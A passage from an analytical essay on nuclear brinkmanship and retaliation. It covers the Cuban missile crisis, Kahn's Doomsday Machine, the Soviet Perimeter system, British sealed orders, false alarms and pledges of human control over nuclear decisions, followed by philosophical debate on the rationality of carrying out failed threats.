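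This view is closer to Schelling's than the critique implies. His list of sources of risk includes panic, madness, false alarms and misread intentions. He also observed that in a crisis, a cool-headed government's decision may depend on who happens to be in the room or which studies are finished. The critique is a stronger objection to models in which the risk grows by itself, because they leave out the person who turns an accident into a war.

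Unpredictability is a separate matter, and it may not give a leader any leverage. In 1969 President Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war, and he sent eighteen bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace. The North Vietnamese saw this as manipulation and noticed that American troops were going home. A leader who really was mad would have a different problem, because nobody could trust him to stop once they had complied.

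Joshua Rovner takes the doubt further in a published debate (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues 2023) on the critique in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*. Leaders tend to think their rivals are more united and better controlled than those rivals really are, so they may mistake an accident for a deliberate act. The accident would then fail to frighten them in the way Schelling had in mind, and it might provoke them. Rovner raises the possibility that these threats neither coerce nor cause escalation. Pauly and McDermott replied that the net effect is still unclear.

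Historians have also questioned whether wars begin through a loss of control. In the same debate, Hymans and colleagues recall Marc Trachtenberg's argument that the theory of inadvertent war rests largely on one case, the crisis of July 1914, where the evidence for it is weak. On his account, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up trying to prevent the war and let events take their course. Trachtenberg called this an abdication of control, though other scholars dispute his reading. If he is right, brinkmanship loses its best-known precedent, but a leader who stops trying to prevent a war is about as dangerous to opponents as one who can't. The difference matters more for prevention, because leaders who expect later generations to hold them responsible may be more careful than leaders who can blame events.

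### What happened in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, after the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. Trachtenberg's study of this crisis supports Schelling more than Trachtenberg's own work on 1914 does. According to Powell, Trachtenberg found that leading American officials believed war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side. They accepted some of that risk and deliberately used it to influence the Soviet leaders.

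Both governments also feared the danger. On 27 October, Kennedy warned in a letter of "a grave risk to the peace of the world" if the crisis continued (Unredacted, *Document Friday*, 2010). Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, welcomed steps to keep the two sides' ships apart and so avoid "irreparable and fatal consequences" (*Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*). This caution is compatible with brinkmanship, which requires only that leaders dislike backing down more than they dislike the risk. But we cannot tell from the letters how much the danger moved Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles, because Kennedy had also offered to lift the quarantine and pledge not to invade Cuba if the missiles were removed.

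Pauly and McDermott list several events during the Cuban Missile Crisis that escaped the leaders' control. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to intercept it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because of standard alert procedures. Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. There were also several false warnings of missile attack. None of these events led to war, because neither leader chose to go to war over them.

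The most alarming incident took place on the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. Accounts differ, but the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, places the critical moment on the night of 27 October, after the submarine had surfaced to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on, firing their cannon. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought the war had begun and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. He couldn't get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

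In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board, says the order came earlier, while the submarine was still under water. American ships had been dropping explosive charges around it for hours, the temperature had reached 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the bad air. Savitsky, unable to reach Moscow, told the officer in charge of the torpedo to make it ready. He then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface. The National Security Archive calls this account of the order controversial. But in both versions, the captain called for the torpedo because he thought the war might have started, and Arkhipov had a part in what happened next.

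Pauly and McDermott are right that a human being kept the last choice, but that person was Savitsky, a submarine captain under extreme strain. Khrushchev, however rational, could not have made the choice for him. Khrushchev could have removed the risk only beforehand, by keeping the torpedoes or the submarines at home. If Savitsky had fired, nuclear war would still not have been certain, because Kennedy would have had to decide how to respond, but he would have been deciding just after a nuclear attack on his ships.

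The Americans knew nothing of the incident at the time, so it put no pressure on them. A risk can only persuade an opponent who perceives it, and the leaders in 1962 were bargaining over known dangers while also running risks they were unaware of. Dobbs (2008) concludes that the real danger came from unpredictable events that neither leader fully controlled. According to Ambinder's review, *Saved By Accident*, the historian Martin Sherwin attributed the peaceful outcome to luck. The crisis therefore supports the claim that shared risk is real and that governments try to exploit it, but it is weaker evidence that they can judge how much risk they are creating.

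### The cost of repetition

Schelling used a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war as an illustration, not as an estimate for any real crisis. If a state goes through fourteen crises, each with an independent 5% risk of war, the chance of war in at least one of them is 1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or about 51%. The total chance passes 50% after 69 crises if the risk is 1% in each, and after two if it is one in three, the lower end of Kennedy's own estimate for the Cuban missile crisis.

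Each crisis may still look worthwhile when it comes. A state with a resolve of 10% would accept a 5% risk if that was sure to bring victory, and it could do the same the following year. Surviving does not show that the bargain was safe. Schelling compared such risks to Russian roulette, where surviving one turn is no reason to think the game harmless. Even if every crisis carried a 5% risk, there would be about an even chance that fourteen in a row ended peacefully.

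The risks may not be independent, though. A crisis that ends peacefully can show the rivals how far each will go, which makes another crisis less likely. Powell cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who argues that the crises over Berlin and Cuba established the limits of what the superpowers could try. Betts also argues that the early Cold War was much more dangerous than the period that followed. New nuclear rivals have not been through that process, and Powell warns that the relative stability after Cuba may be a poor guide to their crises.

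## Can retaliation be left to a machine or to sealed orders?

Pauly and McDermott object that brinkmanship still requires somebody to order the launch. A government could answer this objection by building a device that needs no order. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, imagined one in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage Air Force Magazine later reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014). In his scenario, the United States spends about $10 billion on a device whose only function is to destroy all human life, and buries it thousands of feet underground. Hundreds of sensors around the country feed data to a computer. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over American territory, the computer sets off the device, and nobody can stop it.

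### Kahn's six requirements

*Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writings (Wohlstetter 2010), records that he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents and controllable. The machine easily meets the first four criteria. It threatens everybody, no plea or attack can stop it, an opponent can understand its rule from one sentence, and $10 billion is little for a weapon that would make most others unnecessary. The fifth is harder to meet. Few events could be mistaken for the five nuclear explosions that would trigger the machine, but Kahn considered coding errors an important technical problem.

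Nobody can control Kahn's machine, which is also why its threat is credible. The defender in the territory game gained by losing the ability to give way. Kahn's machine removes the same ability, but in a case where giving way would have saved the species.

Kahn accepted that the machine gave deterrence the best possible chance of working. He rejected it because deterrence might still fail, in which case the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Giving political leaders control of the trigger would not have satisfied him, because he thought no government would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. He believed most decision-makers would rather surrender or accept a large risk of surprise attack than build the machine. He had once worried that some colonel would hear of the idea and draw up a formal requirement for it, but everyone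 he described it to found it unacceptable.

People were also cautious about a smaller gamble. Kahn asked them to choose between two nuclear forces. No attack could disable the first, but it carried a 1% risk of accidental war. The second was safe from accidents, but a clever attack could defeat it. Most people chose the second. If an accidental war and a war started by an attack would be equally bad, the second force is the better choice as long as its weakness adds less than one percentage point to the chance of an attack. A Doomsday Machine, which would leave no survivors anywhere, would have to be far safer.

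He also wrote that perhaps two thirds of the world's people felt no part in the quarrel but felt that the world was theirs too. Rivals might find building such a machine more provocative than anything short of an attack, or even than an attack itself, and would rush to build their own. If each machine also enforced a published list of forbidden acts, building a Doomsday Machine would probably be the first item on both lists.

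A "Homicide Pact Machine" would limit the automatic destruction to the two countries at war. Kahn thought it had many of the same drawbacks in a milder form, and that it was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

### What the Soviet Union built

Soviet engineers worked on a narrower problem. A surprise attack that killed the leadership and cut communications might leave many missiles intact with nobody able to order their launch. Their answer was Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and gave this sequence:

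1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in the Moscow region. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Equipment at the station detects nuclear explosions nearby and any break in communications with the General Staff.
3. If both occur, the equipment composes a launch order, complete with codes, and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away.
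4. Communications rockets at those sites launch automatically. During a flight of about thirty minutes, they broadcast the order to the missile fields, and the missiles fire without any action by local crews.

In Blair's account, a small team at the radio station carries out a few mechanical procedures and everything else is automatic. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked what looked like a routine test of two missiles. The first, a communications rocket, relayed a launch order to the second, an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan that then flew to Kamchatka. According to The Independent, other specialists in 1993 thought Blair's theory was unlikely but by no means impossible.

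The participants disagree about the automatic trigger. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes a 1992 interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. He said the system was in place, light, radioactivity and overpressure would set it off, and nobody would need to push a button. When asked about earthquakes, he said the system was switched off and the military would activate it only in a crisis.

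Nine months later, Viktor Surikov, who said he and his subordinates had designed the sensors, told Hines and colleagues that the trigger "was never realized". Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. A third witness, General Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviets had explored automatic systems, judged them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped developing them. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that several interviewees nevertheless described the trigger as deployed for use in crises.

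The 1984 test can't settle this, because it showed that the rockets could relay an order, which nobody disputes, but not that sensors could originate one. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives the best reason to side with Surikov and Danilevich. He concludes from Soviet documents that leaders discussed the automatic mode in the 1980s but too few supported it, and that the system never operated that way.

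Podvig describes two human decisions. If political and military leaders suspect an attack, they confer and can issue a "preliminary command", which makes a launch physically possible but does not order one. The command also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch if it confirms nuclear explosions and establishes that the leadership and the General Staff's central post are gone. Outsiders don't know how much discretion the officers there have, but someone at the post would still have to assess the situation. If Podvig is right, Perimeter came closer to conditional delegation than to Kahn's machine. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, as saying that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it.

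### Why keep a deterrent secret?

In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday device but fails to announce it in time. According to Slate, the device was meant to deter a surprise attack on the Soviet command, but it could not deter an attacker who had never heard of it. The real Soviet leadership also did not tell the United States about Perimeter.

The payoffs of the territory game illustrate the harm this secrecy could have done. Suppose an aggressor believes that killing the enemy's leaders would cut the chance of retaliation to 5%. It expects an average payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so it attacks. If a secret system has kept the chance at 90%, the aggressor's actual average payoff is −89. The system does not deter the attack, because the aggressor doesn't know about it, and it makes the resulting war far more destructive.

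One answer is that Perimeter was meant to influence the Soviet leaders themselves. They feared that American missiles would destroy the chain of command before they could act, a fear that pushes leaders to launch on a warning that may be false. Perimeter let them give a preliminary command to prepare retaliation and then wait. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), this took considerable pressure off the people who had to decide. Its account relies on notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, gave a similar explanation after the Cold War. In Elster's terms, this was non-strategic precommitment, so it could work without anyone else knowing about it.

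That explains why the system was worth building but not why it was kept secret, since announcing it would have kept the calming effect and also deterred the Americans. Soviet officials considered activating the automatic mode in a "threatening period" and notifying the adversary, but it is less clear why they never adopted the idea. Details of the system might have helped an enemy target or jam it, although a government can announce such a system without giving its location. The Americans might also have disbelieved the announcement, as many disbelieved the 1982 Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Habit may explain the secrecy as much as strategy does.

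Publicizing a retaliation system can also be dangerous. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded President Trump of the Dead Hand in a social media post. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. The episode fits Kahn's worry about provocation better than it fits the theory of deterrence.

### Sealed orders and delegated authority

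Britain openly acknowledges that it has sealed orders for retaliation but keeps their content secret. Each new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the country's four ballistic missile submarines, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letters stay in safes on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. By most accounts, the prime minister can order the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgement or place the submarine under an ally's command.

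An opponent therefore doesn't know how likely retaliation is. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the letter orders retaliation and a 90% chance that the commander would obey such an order. It would then put the chance of retaliation at 18%, about twice the 1/11 needed to deter the aggressor in the territory game. A prime minister who could not bear to order the deaths of millions can easily bluff by writing "do not retaliate", because the only evidence that would expose the bluff is in the safe. This doesn't weaken deterrence as long as nobody finds out.

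The secrecy of sealed orders depends on what prime ministers reveal about themselves. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, said in 2015 that he would not use nuclear weapons. If he had become prime minister, an opponent could have guessed what his sealed letter said.

The letters also leave the last choice with a person. A commander must first conclude that the government no longer exists, reportedly by checking, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. He must then carry out an order whose author is probably dead. But if the enemy cannot find his submarine, he can keep listening for days, whereas officers in charge of missiles in fixed silos may expect to lose them within minutes.

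The United States delegated the authority to retaliate to military commanders in advance, while its leaders were alive and could revoke it. According to Blair, commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, conditions much like Perimeter's. Versions of this "pre-delegation" existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and Blair presumed in 1993 that they were still in force. He added that the military in both countries held all the codes needed for an all-out attack, though many people believed only the presidents had them.

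Delegation makes retaliation more certain, but each person added raises the risk of a wrongful launch. Suppose each commander has an even chance of surviving an attack and retaliating, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing wrongly during a crisis. With five commanders acting independently, the chance that at least one retaliates is 97% and the chance of a wrongful launch is 0.5%. With ten, the chance of retaliation rises by only three points, to 99.9%, while the chance of a wrongful launch doubles to 1%. Savitsky's call for the nuclear torpedo in 1962 suggests that the chance of a wrongful launch may be much higher under strain.

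Soviet planners were warier of independent commanders. Podvig reports that they wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, and that the General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. Rockets that carried an order directly to the silos let them keep central control without trusting every officer in between.

### False alarms and missed attacks

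On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the Soviet centre for early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later it reported several more. The alarm passed automatically to higher command and apparently reached the General Staff. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's visual picture showed no launch. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, expected a real one to involve far more missiles, and knew the system was new and unreliable. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

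Podvig thinks Petrov's reputation as the man who prevented a nuclear war is exaggerated. The General Staff would probably have recognised the mistake anyway, and the leadership could have gone no further than issuing the preliminary command. Korobushin's testimony is less reassuring, because he said that the control system's main aim was to launch as soon as the Soviet Union detected enemy launches, and that a decision could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. But he also said that the military did not consider an attack confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles. In 1983 there were no missiles for the radar to track, so on his account too, the military should have dismissed the alarm.

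A computer that retaliated on the satellite warning alone would have started a war. Podvig describes three other alarms. In January 1978, a radar commander ran the combat computer in training mode while showing his equipment to a visiting party official. He had not told his superiors, and the General Staff received a warning of a Chinese attack. In March 1979, the system treated an American missile trajectory intended for calibration as real. In January 1995, Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket.

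That makes four in eighteen years, and there were other malfunctions. If we assume the chance of a genuine attack was one in a thousand each year, about one alarm in 220 would have been real, and a policy of launching on every alarm would have been wrong more than 99% of the time.

People can make the opposite error and dismiss a genuine warning. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one division obeyed, because the others recognised the order as a mistake. This was fortunate, but officers used to faulty equipment might also dismiss a genuine order. Petrov's reasoning had a similar weakness, since an enemy that knew he expected a large attack could have begun with only a few missiles.

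Mistaken retaliation kills millions of people who would otherwise have lived. Failing to retaliate after a real attack does harm mainly before the attack, if an enemy expects the failure and is tempted to strike. Once the attack has happened, retaliation might still serve some purpose, but it cannot undo the attack. A state can therefore reduce the danger of mistaken retaliation by waiting, as long as its enemy believes that the state's forces will survive the wait.

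Perimeter requires actual explosions for this reason, since no satellite error could meet that condition. Leaving the system off in peacetime reduces the risk further. If an automatic trigger had a one-in-ten-thousand chance each day of firing by mistake, the risk would be 77% over forty years of continuous operation and 0.14% over a two-week crisis. These figures assume a constant daily risk, but Blair warned that the danger of an accidental launch clearly increases in a crisis, which is when the military would switch the system on.

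Requiring two signals helps less if one event can produce both. Suppose sensors have a one-in-a-thousand chance of registering a nuclear explosion when there is no attack, and communications with the leadership have the same chance of failing. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in a million. But an accidental detonation near Moscow could also destroy the communications. If one such explosion in ten did so, the chance of both would be about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might have treated a single detonation as an accident and held their fire. An automatic system would hold fire only if its designers had thought of that case.

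### Pledges of human control

The aim that led to Perimeter is still official doctrine in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) explains that deterrence rests on a credible guarantee that American forces can strike under any circumstances. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) examines the use of artificial intelligence in modernising the equipment behind that guarantee.

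Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out those decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time China had made such a statement with the United States. But when the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 on the risks of artificial intelligence in nuclear command, the United States and Russia both voted against it. No treaty requires any nuclear power to keep a human in the decision.

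Russian policy has moved towards faster decisions, at least on paper. Its 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use in response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and in 2024 the government extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the change may be intended to make attackers less certain, because Russia's geography still leaves its leaders too little time to rely on warnings.

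The wording of these pledges leaves much open. If a person orders a launch after seeing only a computer's assessment, that assessment may have determined the decision. The American, British and French statement covers this case by including the actions that inform a decision, while the statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision itself. It also matters when the person decides. Even in the automatic mode that Soviet leaders declined to adopt, people would have had to switch the system on. A government could describe that as human control, although nobody could have reconsidered after the bombs fell.

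## Is it rational to carry out a threat that has already failed?

A person who keeps the final decision on retaliation may have to make it after an attack. Suppose a state estimates a 50% chance of an attack in which it would lose 100, so its expected loss is 50. If it sincerely intends to retaliate and its enemy knows this, the chance of attack falls to 1%. Retaliating would add 1,000 to the state's loss, so its expected loss is now 1% of 1,100, or 11. Forming the intention therefore reduces its expected loss by 39. But if the attack comes anyway, carrying out the threat makes the state worse off, because it loses 1,100 by retaliating and only 100 by holding back.

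If the enemy believed a bluff, the expected loss would fall to 1. The puzzle arises only where bluffing is likely to fail, perhaps because officials leak or the enemy has good spies. Subgame perfection, which rules out empty threats, implies that the state will not carry out its threat and that its enemy will expect this. Philosophers have argued about whether rationality requires the state to hold back.

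Three plausible claims conflict: that it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, that it is irrational to retaliate once the threat has failed, and that it can't be rational to intend what one knows would be irrational to do. Gregory Kavka and David Lewis rejected the third claim, although Kavka added that a rational agent could not simply decide to have the intention. David Gauthier first rejected the second claim, arguing that retaliating is rational. He later concluded that a rational agent could not sincerely make the threat if carrying it out would be disastrous.

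### Intending to drink a toxin

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case with the same difficulty but no enemy. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention at midnight, you will receive the money in the morning, and you are then free not to drink.

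A day's illness is worth enduring for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so drinking will gain you nothing. Since you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could honestly intend to drink. The contract forbids outside help, such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

Kavka concluded that people cannot intend things at will. Their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. In his toxin puzzle, the million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to actually drink it.

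*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) had already applied this idea to nuclear weapons. It argues that a rational and morally good defender cannot form the intention to retaliate, however many lives the intention would save. The defender would first have to change its own values, for instance through a re-education programme that left it caring more about retribution than about innocent people. Schelling and others had suggested handing retaliation to a vengeful agent or a machine, and Kavka added the option of handing it to the defender's own corrupted future self.

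### Gauthier's defence of retaliation

Gauthier would drink the toxin. In *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994), he imagines that you could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, the million would be worth the miserable night and the day's illness. Gauthier thinks it must also be rational to make up your mind to drink, since that gets you the same million without the miserable night. The weak point in this argument is that the straps take away your choice in the morning, whereas you could still refuse to drink after making up your mind.

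His 1984 defence of nuclear retaliation had the same structure. As MacIntosh (1991) reconstructs it in *Retaliation Rationalized*, a rational agent first chooses the disposition that best serves its aims and then acts on it. The act is rational because choosing the disposition was rational, even if the act itself does only harm.

Mark Vorobej objected that the best disposition changes once the attack has happened. Beforehand, a disposition to retaliate reduces the state's expected loss from 50 to 11. Afterwards, it raises the loss from 100 to 1,100. An agent that keeps whatever disposition serves it best will therefore drop this one just when it is needed, and will know this in advance. Gauthier answered that the agent allowed for the chance of failure when it first chose. MacIntosh finds this inadequate, because deterrence could still succeed when the agent chose, but after the attack only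 the harm remains. Brams and Kilgour similarly objected that Gauthier's calculation is sensible only if some precommitment ensures that the threat will be carried out.

MacIntosh nevertheless thinks retaliation can be rational. If wanting to retaliate would better serve the state's present aims, the state should come to want it, and retaliating would then satisfy its preferences. Lewis had already raised a problem with this in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (Lewis, 1984). A desire implanted for this purpose may conflict with everything else the agent wants, so acting on it would satisfy that desire but not the agent's aims as a whole.

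Gauthier called it inconsistent to accept a deterrent policy and reject the actions it requires. Lewis answered that forming an intention to retaliate and retaliating later are different acts, so the first can be right and the second wrong. He thought it sad that forming the right intention may cause the wrong retaliation.

This seems the most convincing answer about what is rational, but it doesn't help a state form the intention to retaliate. A state that agreed with Lewis would know beforehand that it ought not to retaliate, and would be in the same position as the person who must intend at midnight to drink the toxin later.

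### Why Gauthier changed his mind

By 1994 Gauthier had withdrawn his defence of deterrence. He now held that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than you would have expected to be without making it. Drinking the toxin meets this test because you end up a million dollars richer. Returning a neighbour's help with the harvest also meets it, even if you are about to retire and will never see him again, because you still do better than if you had both harvested alone. Retaliation does not meet it, because it leaves the state with a loss of 1,100, when without the threat it could have lost at most 100.

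The farmer who has to return the help has already received what he wanted from his promise, but a state has to retaliate only after its threat has failed. Gauthier came to think it irrational for the state to ignore that failure.

The test is also too strict for some promises. In one of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help has a 0.8 probability of being worth 8 to a farmer and is otherwise worth nothing, so it is worth 6.4 on average. No help is worth 5, so a promise seems worthwhile. But if the farmer is unlucky, keeping the promise would leave him worse off than never having made it, so the test does not require him to keep it. His neighbour foresees this and expects helping to be worth 8 on average. Not helping is worth 9 to the neighbour, so they exchange no help.

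Gauthier's remedy was to judge the whole policy to which a commitment belongs. Suppose a policy of making threats has saved a firm 1,200 in earlier disputes. The firm can rationally carry out one failed threat at a cost of 1,000, because it would still be 200 ahead. But he held that no past gains could outweigh the loss from carrying out what he called an apocalyptic threat, one whose failure would oblige its maker to bring utter disaster on itself. A rational agent therefore cannot sincerely make such a threat, even when making it would be the agent's best hope.

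### Acting on the policy one would have chosen

Some later theorists returned to something like Gauthier's earlier view. Their favourite example comes from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). A man whose car has broken down in the desert offers a stranger a large reward to drive him home, payable on arrival. But he is a hopeless liar and never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He knows he would gain nothing by paying once he was home. The stranger can see that he wouldn't pay, so the man spends the night in the desert.

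*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) makes the ride a matter of life and death. Being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the driver's reward is $1,000, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. If she is equally accurate about honest people, someone who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and someone who would not pay loses $990,000.

Under causal decision theory, an agent compares the effects its possible actions would cause, so it should keep the money after the ride. Under functional decision theory, it should pay, because it asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it. Two working calculators given the same sum must show the same answer, although neither affects the other. The driver's forecast and the passenger's later choice are connected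 in a similar way. The agent therefore acts as it would have precommitted to act, without needing a commitment device.

By this reasoning, the state in the opening example should retaliate, because it loses 11 under a policy of retaliating and 50 under a policy of holding back. By Gauthier's later test, it should not retaliate, although both approaches support paying the driver. They differ on whether an agent should still follow a good policy after learning that it has turned out badly this time.

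The two cases also differ in how accurately others must read the agent for sincerity to be the better policy. In the desert, being the sort of person who pays is better if the driver is right just over half the time, because the payment is only a thousandth of what the ride is worth. Retaliation does the state ten times as much harm as the attack, so even a few misreadings matter a lot. Suppose the enemy attacks with a 1% chance if it expects retaliation and a 50% chance if it doesn't, and is equally good at recognising sincere threats and bluffs. A state that would really retaliate then does better than one that is bluffing if the enemy is right more than about 93% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the sincere state expects to lose 65 and the bluffer 45, on a scale where the attack itself is a loss of 100.

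If retaliation caused a loss of a million instead of 1,000, a perfect reading would not help. At a 1% chance of attack, the state's expected loss would be about 10,000, compared with 50 if it made no threat. The threat would be worth making only if it reduced the chance of attack below about one in 20,000.

It is unclear how governments could predict each other's decisions this accurately. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling another agent's decisions to judging that agent by its reputation. No government has a reputation for retaliating after its own destruction.

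Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge a gap in the theory. Their agent has to consider what would follow if its decision procedure gave an output that it logically cannot give, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this. They regard the problem as technical, since people reason this way fairly well in practice.

Their main argument for the theory is that agents who follow it get better results. They also object that followers of causal decision theory would switch to another theory before facing such problems if they could. Parfit had discussed a similar complaint about the theory that each person should do whatever is best for himself. If being trustworthy would be better for the man in the desert, this theory implies that he should become trustworthy, and if he fails to, the fault isn't in the theory. Parfit saw no contradiction in a theory on which people should sometimes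 make themselves disposed to act irrationally. Anyone who accepts this can agree that the state should make itself disposed to retaliate and still think that retaliating would be a mistake.

### Anger, honour and duty

All these proposals assume that an agent can acquire the disposition it needs. Parfit considered only motives that a person could come to have, given human nature and that person's character. People can change themselves by forming habits, changing jobs or choosing their company, but not with much precision. Nobody can arrange to be merciful except when a particular enemy has launched a particular attack.

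But people already have some dispositions that could lead them to carry out a failed threat. Kavka noted that a vengeful agent, who wants to punish a great wrong whatever the cost to others, can easily form the intention to retaliate, which a rational and good agent cannot. He also allowed that someone who took pride in never breaking a promise to himself could easily intend to drink the toxin. In an online discussion, *How can humans make precommitments?*, one participant suggests that people evolved a lust for revenge and a sense of honour because commitments are useful. Others suggest relying on guilt and duty, or giving control of the weapons to people trained to retaliate as part of their job. Another answers "We can't", posting from a throwaway account so that they can still pretend otherwise.

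Anger suits this purpose because it comes after the injury, when calculation would favour holding back. It doesn't have to be reliable. Suppose the enemy thinks there is a one-in-five chance that anger will prevail, and this keeps the chance of attack at 1%. The state's expected loss is then 1% of 300, or 3, which is lower than if it were certain to retaliate.

However, anger also responds to insults, accidents and false alarms. The vengeful state saves 47 compared with making no threat. If a needless war meant a loss of 1,000, a temper that made one 4.7 percentage points more likely would cancel that saving. Anger may also be absent when a leader decides in advance. A British prime minister, for example, writes the sealed letters in peacetime, with no attack to avenge.

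Duty is a steadier motive, and it probably matters more in a military chain of command, where officers may carry out an order they would never have given. Lewis gave honour and sworn obedience some moral weight but thought they "fade into insignificance" when the stakes are high enough. If officers agree with him, their sense of duty will be weakest when the stakes are highest, which is when deterrence most depends on it.

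### Can it be right to intend what it would be wrong to do?

So far "right" has meant effective. But retaliation would also kill millions of people who had no part in the attack, and most moral traditions hold that intending a wrong is itself wrong. Kavka explains the appeal of this principle with an example: a man whose murder plan fails only because his victim has a heart attack first seems just as bad as a murderer. Making the intention conditional changes little, since someone who fully intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult is hardly innocent just because no insult comes.

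The philosopher Anthony Kenny used the principle to condemn nuclear deterrence. Kavka argued that the principle fails for intentions formed to deter. An ordinary intention matters mainly because of the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention affects other people's conduct directly, and if it works, the act never happens. The person who forms it may have no desire to carry it out. Kavka therefore held that forming the intention can be right if it is probably necessary and very likely to succeed, and if the harm threatened is at most roughly equal to the harm prevented. The last condition would exclude a threat to end the human race in response to anything less.

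Kavka's conclusion implies that if a government's intention to retaliate is already preventing a war, it might be wrong for the government to give up that intention. He also compares three people who could prevent a disaster only by corrupting themselves. One refuses, one succeeds, and one sincerely tries but is too good to manage it. Kavka suspects that people admire the third most, even though he doesn't prevent the disaster.

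Lewis was willing to call an officer who protects his country by standing ready to commit a massacre both a benefactor and a fiend, and saw no need for a single verdict. But he thought actual nuclear deterrence did not involve this paradox. Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, distinguishes people who defend deterrence because some uses of the weapons might be legitimate from those who defend it while rejecting every use, and Lewis belongs to the first group. He argued that after an attack, a president would not know how much of the country had survived, what the enemy still had, or whether a counterattack might stop the war, so nobody could be sure that retaliation would be useless. He thought it was permissible to intend to strike back only if, and only as far as, it was right, and that this intention would be enough to deter any enemy.

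This argument is stronger when the person deciding knows less. It applies better to a president in the first hour of a war than to the commander of a hidden submarine, who can listen for days and may become fairly sure that no country is left to defend. It does not apply to a weapon like Kahn's Doomsday Machine, because everyone would know beforehand that using it could save nobody.

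## How can others tell a commitment from a bluff?

An enemy can't see a state's intentions. It has to guess from speeches, treaties and troop movements whether the state means what it says. As Schelling (1966) pointed out in *The Art of Commitment*, even a true statement of intent may fail to convince anyone. This is a problem for Lewis's view that a state could deter any enemy by intending to strike back only as far as was right.

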